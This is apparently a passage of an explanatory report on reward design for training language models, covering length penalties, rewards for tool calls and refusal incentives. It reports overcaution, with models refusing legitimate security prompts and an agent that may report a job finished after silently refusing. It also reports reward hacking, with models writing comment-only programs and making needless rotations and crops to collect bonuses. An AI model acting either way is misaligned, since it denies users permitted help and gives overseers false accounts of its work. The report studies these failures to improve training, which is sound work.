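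With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method reduced the average answer on GSM8K from 1,629 to 218 tokens, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On the 2024 AIME, answers shortened from 12,816 to 9,056 tokens and accuracy went from 54.7% to 55.7%. A competing penalty, which compares each answer's length with the average for the same problem and so acts as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones, lowered AIME accuracy to 48.7%. The figures are averages over three training runs, but the AIME has only 30 problems, so the 1-point gain could easily be due to chance.

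Training only on short answers is a poor substitute for a length penalty. When Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 answers and trained models on the 8 shortest, responses grew longer on both models they tested. They suggest this method also discards long wrong answers, which the model needs to learn to avoid.

### Where penalties lowered accuracy

A penalty can damage performance on hard tests even if it looks harmless on easier ones. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several penalties. All the trained versions in the table also received a reward for steps that raised the model's probability of the right answer. The last column gives the average length over five mathematics benchmarks.

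| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.7% | 83.4% | 35.1% | 9,775 |
| No length penalty | 32.5% | 85.7% | 42.7% | 5,726 |
| Static penalty per step | 25.2% | 83.7% | 43.0% | 2,250 |
| Penalty on excess length, spread evenly | 32.9% | 86.4% | 44.5% | 4,676 |
| Penalty on excess length, weighted by step | 33.9% | 86.5% | 45.1% | 3,486 |

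The static penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every step. It produced the shortest answers and matched the version without a penalty on OlympiadBench, but on the AIME it cancelled the whole gain from training.

The last two versions penalise a correct answer only if it is longer than the median correct answer to the same problem. This limit is usually higher for hard problems, because their correct answers are usually longer. The weighted version also puts most of the penalty on steps that did little to raise the probability of the correct answer. It used about a quarter fewer tokens than the even version, with the same average accuracy over the five benchmarks, but scored slightly lower on the 2025 AIME (23.3% compared with 25.4%).

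The paper credits the weighted method with shortening answers by 64% while raising accuracy. The version without a length penalty achieved most of both improvements, reducing average length by 41% and raising average accuracy from 47.7% to 52.5%. The weighted penalty cut the remaining length by 39% and raised accuracy by another 0.9 percentage points.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a more complete failure in an e-commerce team's model, which reads a shopper's recent activity, writes a short rationale and predicts the next search. The team first added a fixed length penalty that applied to good and bad predictions alike. This seemed to work early on, with a quality score of 72.8% and a median rationale of 6 tokens. As training continued, the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, compared with 73.2% for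 a version trained on quality alone.

The predictions still read well, scoring 0.81 for expression against 0.76 for the version trained on quality alone, but their score for fitting the shopper's behaviour had fallen from 0.76 to 0.39. The team then penalised only predictions that were already good enough, and only for tokens beyond a set budget. Written reasoning reappeared in 97.4% of outputs, and quality rose to 74.0%. A later version set the budget separately for each shopper and multiplied the quality score by a discount for excess length, so that a short rationale couldn't make up for a bad prediction. Its quality score reached 78.6%, with a median of 14 tokens. Part of this score came from a language model that also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

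### Whether people can still read the reasoning

A length penalty can remove the written reasoning that a person would use to check an answer. In the RecGPT experiment, many rationales shrank at one stage to a single token. The team tested whether this token summarised the reasoning. Deleting it lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with a shuffled token made almost no difference. The token marked where the model should begin its prediction, and a reader could not learn from it why the model had made that prediction.

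Shorter reasoning can also remain clear. In an example from Ling and colleagues, the original model used 265 tokens to work out how much more two friends needed to earn, stating each calculation twice. The trained model used 54 tokens and still showed both the addition and the subtraction, omitting only the repetition. However, one school problem is weak evidence about long proofs.

These results cover how much text remains and whether it helps the model, but they don't directly measure how well a person can follow it. Even a careful penalty can discourage text that would help a reader. Li, Li and colleagues judge a step by how much it raises the model's own probability of the right answer. If the model repeats a calculation to check it, that probability may not change, so the step receives a large share of the penalty, although a person reviewing the solution might want to see the check.

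## Rewards and penalties for tool calls

A language model can also check a calculation by running it as code, or look up a fact instead of recalling it. To call a tool, the model writes a search query or a short program between two markers. The surrounding software runs the query or program and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. It may call tools several more times before it answers, and the whole exchange is one rollout. Training changes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, including those in the call, but usually leaves out the text the tool returned.

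The usual reward is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *TACO* (2026) points out that a redundant block of code then gets credit just for appearing in a correct solution. The paper instead scores each call by the difference it makes, comparing the rollout before the call with the rollout after it.

### Overuse without a bonus

Under an outcome reward, a useless call costs nothing if the answer is right. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express this as a condition for when the best policy calls a tool:

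$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

R is the reward for a right answer, ΔC is the extra cost of using the tool, and λ is the weight of that cost in the reward. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so even a 0.01 percentage point gain in accuracy justifies a call. If the gain is exactly zero, the expected reward is the same with or without the call. A model that learned to call tools on hard questions can then keep calling them on easy ones, because nothing in the reward discourages it.

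The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, allowing up to 16 calls to a Python interpreter per problem. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls. For each model, the researchers estimated a reasonable upper bound by averaging, across problems, the highest number of calls it needed for a correct answer before reinforcement learning. The trained models consistently exceeded this bound.

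The bound may be too low, because a model that learns to solve harder problems may need more calls than its earlier version ever used successfully. A second experiment gives better evidence of waste. Zeng and colleagues continued training with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and deducted 0.05 per call from right answers. A right answer that used all 16 calls still earned 0.2, so right answers always earned more than wrong ones. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

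| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Calls | Accuracy, with penalty | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

Across the three tests, the model made two-thirds fewer calls and lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy. On the school problems in GSM8K, it cut nearly all its calls and lost no accuracy. The experiment covers only Python and mathematics, where a model can often work out the answer itself, which it can't do for a fact it never learned.

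Models also call tools largely regardless of need. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions that it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, yet it often made no call on questions it nearly always got wrong. Needless calls may also reduce accuracy. On GSM8K problems that a group of models trained with reinforcement learning usually solved without tools, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.9% when the models had access to tools. Zeng and colleagues attribute such losses to the extra text that calls add. However, they chose these problems by the models' scores without tools, so some of the drop probably reflects luck in those scores.

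### A fixed price per call

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each call carries a penalty of 0.1, a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The same switching condition applied to the robot's left moves. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 55% of the time from memory and 62% of the time after one search. Searching earns an average of 0.62 without the penalty and 0.52 with it, while not searching earns 0.55 either way. Under the penalty, the best policy is therefore not to search, and the model gets seven more of these questions wrong in every hundred.

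How strongly a penalty discourages tool calls depends on the rest of the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' scheme, a wrong answer loses a point and the penalty for calls applies only to right answers. Under this scheme, the same search raises the average reward from 0.10 to about 0.21, and it would still raise the reward if it increased accuracy only to 57%.

A penalty can also stop a model from learning to use a tool well, just as the robot stopped using the lever before it had learned to open the door. If clumsy early searches raise accuracy by only 5 percentage points, a penalty of 0.1 per call makes searches rarer, even if practised searches would raise accuracy by 40 points. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this argument against strong penalties early in training and add that such penalties can make training unstable.

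Avoiding tools can also be the best policy under the reward. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images. Its reward included a score for tool use that gave full marks to a rollout with no calls. Calling a tool could not raise this score, and the model ended up never using one.

*CARE-PO* (2026) notes that a reward for efficiency can also give all the rollouts in a group the same score. If a right answer is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.1, a right answer after ten calls scores zero, as does a wrong answer with no calls. If a group contains only these two kinds of rollout, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

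### Rewarding the fewest calls that work

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, argue that a model should reach the right answer with as few tool calls as possible, because calls take time and money. They also worry about "cognitive offloading", where a model relies on a tool to reason for it and misses the chance to improve its own reasoning. They report that this was worse in larger models.

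Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC) assumes that each model needs some minimum number of tool calls to answer a given question. A strong model may need none where a weak one needs two, so a single limit for all models and questions would be wrong. OTC multiplies the reward for correctness by a coefficient that falls as the number of calls rises. A wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model made, so the model gains nothing by giving up.

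The version for PPO, which sees one rollout per question at a time, uses the coefficient

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

where m is the number of calls and c controls how quickly the coefficient falls. With c = 2, a right answer keeps its full value with no calls, 71% of it with one call and 50% with two. With c = 10, one call leaves 97%. The choice of c therefore matters as much as the choice of a flat penalty. At c = 2, one search would have to raise accuracy from 55% to 78% to be worthwhile.

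The version for GRPO estimates the minimum number of calls from the group of rollouts. It takes the fewest calls used in any correct rollout, compares the other correct rollouts with that number, and lowers the estimate if a later rollout succeeds with fewer. If every correct rollout used at least one search, a single search is not penalised. But if one rollout guesses correctly without searching, the minimum becomes zero and every search on that question counts as excess.

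In experiments with search and code, OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy. It also raised "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by the number of calls, by up to 215.4%. That measure can rise even when the model gives fewer right answers. For example, going from 60 right answers with 100 calls to 50 right answers with 40 calls raises productivity from 0.6 to 1.25.

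*AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC consistently lost accuracy on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in one case by 14.2%. The paper's method, which adapts the penalty to the difficulty of the question, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 6.6 points over a baseline without a penalty and cut tool calls by 44.4%. The comparison with OTC is indirect because OTC's code wasn't public and the *AdaTIR* team had to adapt its method to OTC's benchmarks.

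### Finding out whether the model needs the tool

If every rollout in a group uses a tool, the group can't show that the tool was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues found that existing algorithms produced very few rollouts without tools. Their method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), ensures that each group includes some. For each question, at least two of the 16 rollouts receive a prompt that forbids tools, and the software blocks any call they attempt.

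The method then gives each rollout an efficiency coefficient:

$$\varepsilon_i = e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}$$

Here c_i is the number of calls in rollout i, and c_min is the fewest calls in any correct rollout, or zero if none was correct. The researchers set β to 1, so one call above the minimum gives a coefficient of 0.37 and two give 0.14. A rollout without calls always has a coefficient of 1.

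Next, the method measures the question's difficulty d as the share of rollouts that got it wrong, and multiplies the reward by

$$d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon_i$$

On a hard question, d is close to 1, so the multiplier stays close to 1 however many calls the model makes. If 14 of 16 rollouts solve an easy question and 2 of 16 solve a hard one, d is 0.125 for the easy question and 0.875 for the hard one.

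| Calls above the minimum | Multiplier, easy question | Multiplier, hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

This protects tool use early in training, when the model gets most questions wrong. In the experiments, different values of β gave similar results for roughly the first 25 steps. Later, a moderate β improved performance and a very large one reduced accuracy.

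The penalty is still severe on questions of medium difficulty. For the search that raises accuracy from 55% to 62%, d is about 0.4 and one extra call leaves a multiplier of about 0.6. If one of the rollouts without tools succeeds, the average reward is about 0.38 with the search and 0.55 without it, so EAPO discourages this search more strongly than the flat penalty of 0.1 did. The formula also makes the punishment for badly formatted rollouts milder when they include extra calls, because multiplying their starting reward of −1 by 0.24 gives −0.24.

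Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with plain GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks and four benchmarks whose questions require searching. The table gives average accuracy for mathematics and average F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, for search.

| Model and task | Score, GRPO | Calls | Score, EAPO | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
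| Qwen2.5-3B, search questions | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, search questions | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

The larger model made fewer calls on search questions but not on mathematics. It averaged 1.01 calls on GSM8K, where the original model scored 90.2% without tools and the EAPO model scored 92.0%. A method meant to teach a model when not to use a tool should have removed most of those calls. Zeng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy on GSM8K with 0.3 calls under a flat penalty, although the two teams trained their models differently.

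Only part of EAPO's gain in accuracy came from its reward for efficiency. EAPO also gives extra weight to low-confidence tokens in right answers and high-confidence tokens in wrong ones. Removing the efficiency and difficulty terms from the 7-billion-parameter model's training lowered its F1 on the search benchmark HotpotQA from 54.1 to 51.2 and raised its average number of tool calls from 1.99 to 3.49. Removing the token weights instead lowered F1 to 51.4 and calls to 1.48.

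### Bonuses for using a tool

Developers sometimes have the opposite problem, which is that a model that has never used a tool well may not try it often enough to learn. Bonuses for tool calls are common when training agents that reason about images by cropping, rotating or enhancing them. If a right answer earns 1 point without a tool and 1.2 with one, the policy that earns the most reward uses the tool even if this lowers accuracy from 90% to 76%.

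*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus for successful tool use together with correctness. The share of rollouts with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally. According to the paper, tools can help a model learn early in training even if the finished model rarely uses them.

Agents that call tools more often don't necessarily use them better. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compared agents that reasoned at length before each call with agents that reasoned briefly and called often. The agents that reasoned at length made fewer calls, succeeded with over 70% of them and performed better overall. This correlation doesn't prove that making fewer calls improved performance.

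A bonus for each successful call is easy to exploit. In *CodeDance* (2025), a model rewarded this way wrote programs that contained only comments, so they ran without errors but did nothing. A reward for partly correct output can have a similar effect. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) trained small models to choose functions from a list and fill in their arguments. When the penalty for redundant calls was small, the models hedged by adding extra ones.

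Paprunia and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward for functions and arguments by the number of expected calls divided by the number made. Suppose a model rates two functions as equally likely to be the right one and can supply the right arguments for both. Valid formatting earns 0.125 points, and the right function with the right arguments earns another 0.875. Calling both functions would earn 1 point without the correction and 0.5625 with it. Guessing one also earns 0.5625 on average, so the correction removes the gain from hedging. It barely discourages a second call that the task requires.

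To stop its model from avoiding tools, *S1-VL* added a bonus for making at least one call. It also changed the tool score to give nothing for zero calls, full marks for one and less with each further call. These changes worked, but they favour one call on every question, including those the model could answer from the original image alone.

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, tried to reward only the tools each problem required. They had rotated or flipped many of the training images, so they knew which correction was right. The model received a bonus for the first correct use of each required tool. For cropping, the bonus depended on how much the crop overlapped the relevant region, and later crops earned more only if they improved on the best one so far.

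Without further penalties, the model exploited these bonuses. It tried rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, since one of them was likely to earn the bonus. It also kept cropping for tiny improvements after it had found the answer. In one case it turned an image the right way up on the first try, then kept calling orientation tools until the orientation was wrong again, and failed the task.

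The researchers added three penalties of 0.5 points each. The model is penalised if it takes more than one turn beyond the number of required tools, if it gets a right answer by relying on a crop that barely overlaps the relevant region, or if it rotates or flips an image when no tool is needed. The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on V\*, a benchmark for cropping, and MVToolBench, where the model must correct an image's orientation and then crop it. Every trained version also received a reward for right answers.

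| Version | V\* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| Bonuses and penalties | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| Penalties without bonuses | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Bonuses without penalties | 71.2 | 55.9 |

The bonuses helped on both benchmarks when combined with the penalties. Without the penalties, the model scored lower on V\* than it had before training. Both the bonuses and the penalties depend on labels for the required tools, which developers rarely have for ordinary requests.

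For tools without such labels, Guo and colleagues compared eight rollouts of the same problem. If rollouts that used an optional tool were right more often, and at most one rollout succeeded without it, they gave right answers that used the tool a bonus proportional to the difference in accuracy. For example, if four of five rollouts succeed with a contrast filter and none of three succeed without it, the difference is 0.8, and at a weight of 0.2 each successful use earns an extra 0.16 points. The researchers also added a fixed bonus for any right answer that used an optional tool, which favours the tool even where it made no difference.

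Another way to keep a model from exploiting a bonus for tool calls is to score what a call produces. In *CodeV* (2025), a language model judged whether the processed image showed an object mentioned in the question. During training, the average number of calls fell while the scores for accuracy and tool use rose.

### Calls triggered by an irrelevant cue

A model can also learn to call a tool in response to a cue unrelated to the task. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each training run, they added a cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. One cue was a label that looked like a web index number, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third was an instruction about how to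 mark the final answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue. The web index label raised the share of searches by 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K, from 0.9% to 40.1%, and by 19.9 points on the harder DeepMath problems. The "reference" tag raised it by 20.1 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on DeepMath, and the answer instruction raised it by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 21.7 on DeepMath. In models trained without a cue, the share rose by at most 1.8 points.

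A test of final answers could easily miss this behaviour. With the web index label, the model searched on two-fifths of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems. This caused almost no needless use of Python on factual questions. Their explanation is that only search became tied to a cue, because the model had learned to use search well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45 to 50%.

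The meaning of the cue mattered too. Adding the programming cues to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and adding the search cues to mathematics problems produced no meaningful increase in needless Python calls. The study therefore suggests that a large increase in needless calls requires both a tool the model has learned well and a cue that suggests that tool. But the model learned only one of the two tools well, so some other difference between search and Python could also explain the results.

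The effect also depended on how reliably the cue appeared with search. For the answer instruction, the increase on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, 11.7 points when it did so 80% of the time, and zero at 70%. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, for 30 training steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

### Asking a judge whether a call was necessary

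To remove the effect, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every call during training. The judge received the original question, the type of tool and the query or code, and assessed whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. Trivial arithmetic, formatting and double-checking counted as unnecessary. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points. A necessary call added nothing, so the model couldn't increase its reward just by making more calls that the judge would approve.

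With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without a cue. When the cue was present, the model was also more accurate with the penalty than without it. On GSM8K with the web index label, its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

These results don't show that the model learned to tell necessary searches from unnecessary ones. The reported tests of the penalty cover only mathematics, where search is rarely needed, so a penalty on every search might have worked as well. A test on factual questions would show whether the model still searched when it lacked the answer.

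The judge's standard may also be wrong for the model in training. A small model may need Python for a multiplication that a competent model can do unaided, but the judge would count the call as unnecessary. Two such calls cancel the one-point reward for a right answer, and with a third, the right answer scores lower than a wrong one without calls. EAPO's forced rollouts avoid this problem because they test what the model itself can do, but two attempts are too few for a reliable test. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time without tools will succeed at least once in two attempts 51% of the time, and EAPO will then treat its searches as excess.

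## Rewards for refusing unsafe requests

A language model can avoid the penalty for a harmful answer by not answering, just as it can avoid the penalty for a tool call by not calling the tool. Safety training often rewards a refusal whenever a prompt falls in a forbidden category, such as weapons or hacking. These categories also contain harmless requests, and a reward for refusing those is an action preference because the refusal prevents no harm.

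### The refusal threshold

Suppose complying earns 1 point on a harmless request and −L on a harmful one, while refusing earns b on either. If a request has probability p of being harmful, complying earns (1 − p) − pL on average. Refusing earns more when

$$p > \frac{1-b}{1+L}$$

With L = 9 and b = 0, the model should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 10%. Raising b to 0.5 halves the threshold to 5%. Suppose the model receives a hundred chemistry questions that it can't tell apart, and seven come from people who mean harm. Without the bonus, answering all of them earns 93 − 63 = 30 points, which beats refusing. With the bonus, refusing all of them earns 50 points, so the model refuses, and the 93 people who meant no harm get no answer.

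If the trainer could give the bonus only for refusing harmful requests, the threshold would be 1/(1 + L + b), or about 9.5%. Most of the shift therefore comes from the bonus for refusing harmless requests in the category.

A low threshold can also be right. If the possible harm is severe enough that L = 99, the model should refuse at a 1% risk even without a bonus. L can differ between a minor theft and a biological weapon, but a bonus of 0.5 halves the threshold for both.

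Below the threshold, the model complies in full. If four of the hundred questions came from people who meant harm, the best policy would give all hundred a complete answer, even with the bonus. A model that can only comply or refuse can't explain the general chemistry while leaving out the dangerous step. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless questions, and raising it does the reverse.

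### From evasive answers to rules for refusing

Early preference training unintentionally rewarded refusals. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on people's judgments of which responses were more helpful and which were less harmful. A follow-up paper that year, *Constitutional AI*, reported that this assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. It attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

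Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI made the reward explicit in 2024 with rule-based rewards. A language model checks each response against short statements, such as "the response apologises" or "the response lectures the user". Different statements count when the policy calls for an answer, a brief refusal or a more sympathetic refusal. This gives developers close control over how a refusal sounds, and it can penalise refusals of permitted requests. But someone first has to decide which kind of response each prompt should get.

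### Requests that look alike

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. A prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than the presence of such words did, so the models weren't simply reacting to a list of words.

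The models refused more often when told that the user had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the defending team or the competition, and removing those statements lowered the rate to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. A true statement can raise the estimated risk towards the threshold if attackers make the same claim more often than defenders do.

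Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of the opposite error. They sent OpenAI's model o3, which had been through refusal training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that asked more bluntly. The wording changed the apparent intent, but a full answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

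### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose a method called safe-completion training. The model first learns from examples to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader then scores how helpful the response is (h) and another how well it follows the safety policy (s), each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

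$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation sets s to 0, so the response gets no reward, while a minor violation only reduces the reward. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as giving a clear reason for declining or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

Suppose a full answer to the pyrotechnics question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. A refusal with useful alternatives might get 0.4, and a bare refusal close to zero. The reward no longer includes a fixed bonus b for refusing, so a refusal is rewarded only to the extent that its content helps.

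The product has its own weakness. It never falls below zero, so a dangerous answer earns no less than a useless refusal, as if L were zero in the threshold formula. If the model could choose only between a full answer and the refusal worth 0.4, the full answer would have the higher expected reward unless the chance of a zero safety score exceeded 60%. The general answer reduces this incentive, since its reward is higher than the full answer's expected reward once that chance exceeds 40%. The model also learns the written policy before reinforcement learning begins, which should help it predict the safety score.

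OpenAI changed the policy along with the reward. The model should now judge whether its response would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the prompt seeks instructions for wrongdoing. For example, it can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with an overview of well-known methods. The policy keeps one rule about the prompt, which is that the model should refuse to give even otherwise allowed information if the user states an intention to cause harm.

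### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the answers. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts with unclear intent. It was about as safe as the other version on harmless and malicious prompts, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

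The helpfulness of safe responses, rated on a four-point scale, rose slightly for harmless and unclear prompts and by more than 1 point for malicious ones. Much of the larger gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with concrete alternatives 3. Training had rewarded such alternatives.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they judged 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table also includes o3 and its successor, GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways.

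| Human judgment | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Response is the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also rated a third fewer responses clearly unsafe in the controlled comparison, and half as many in the comparison with o3.

Biology is harder, since many dangerous questions resemble ordinary research questions. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled versions were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Among the unsafe answers from o3, 42.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

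The benefits were limited to some categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the faster model gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and attributes its significant improvement on requests for illegal advice to safe-completions. But gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be of low severity.

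### The case for a plain refusal

A fixed rule makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. A developer who builds a school chatbot can tell parents that it won't discuss making weapons, and can test that promise with a list of prompts. If the model may answer in general terms, the developer has to read each answer and decide whether it is too specific.

Plain refusals are also easier to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. It is less clear whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information, which is true of some safe-completions.

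A reward for partial answers also depends more on the grader's estimate of harm than a plain refusal rule does, because the rule only requires the grader to recognise a refusal. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and deserves 0 for safety, but the grader overlooks a dangerous step and gives it 0.7 for safety. The answer then earns 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, more than the safe general answer's 0.6, and training makes such answers more likely.

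Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows how a partial answer can go too far. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one test, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded such responses strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Someone who prioritises harm reduction might prefer them to a bare refusal, so graders can reasonably disagree about the right safety score.

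These advantages matter most where a small detail could do great damage and the developer can't rely on the grader to detect it. For the broad range of ambiguous requests, the controlled comparison supports safe-completions, because they gave more help with no overall loss of safety.

### Over-refusal in current models

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models in August 2026. The table shows how often each model refused, according to two language-model judges that had to agree. The first three benchmarks contain harmless requests that look unsafe, and StrongREJECT contains harmful ones.

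| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

Over-refusal has nearly vanished on the older XSTest but remains common on newer, harder sets. A lower threshold for refusing can't fully explain the differences between models, because it would raise refusals of both harmless and harmful requests. Haiku 4.5 refused three times as many of the harmless FalseReject prompts as Gemini 3 Flash, but only 3 percentage points more of the harmful requests, so Gemini 3 Flash was better at telling the two kinds apart.

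The table leaves out requests that a separate classifier stopped before Opus 5 could finish answering. These blocks made up half of all refusals across the benchmarks, and including them brings the total refusal rate on StrongREJECT to about 97%. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Changing the training reward would therefore address only the smaller share of these mistaken refusals.

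Some of this blocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a safety margin of very likely benign content that the company's classifier still blocks and passes to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology margin.

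A system prompt can shift the balance between safety and over-refusal without retraining. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, adding the system prompt used on its website raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5% and refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. Both over-refusal rates are far below those on FalseReject, so a low rate is hard to interpret without information on how closely the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

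To test models as agents, Anthropic gives them coding tools and runs each of 61 malicious and 61 permitted security tasks ten times. The June results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, and the September results come from the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Test and model | Refused malicious tasks | Helped with permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| June, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
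| June, Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| September, Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| September, Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| September, Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| September, Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |

In June, Sonnet 5 refused more malicious tasks and more permitted tasks than its predecessor, as would be expected if its threshold for refusing were lower. After Anthropic updated the test, the same model's rate of helping with permitted tasks rose by 5 percentage points, so much of the apparent loss of helpfulness depended on the test. In September, Mythos 5 refused exactly as many malicious tasks as Sonnet 5 but helped with more of the permitted ones.

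A small refusal rate can matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent securing a network may fail silently and report the job as finished. If each step of a ten-step job had an independent 3% chance of refusal and the agent couldn't retry, it would complete the job only about 74% of the time.

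## Rewards for admitting ignorance and for claims nobody checks

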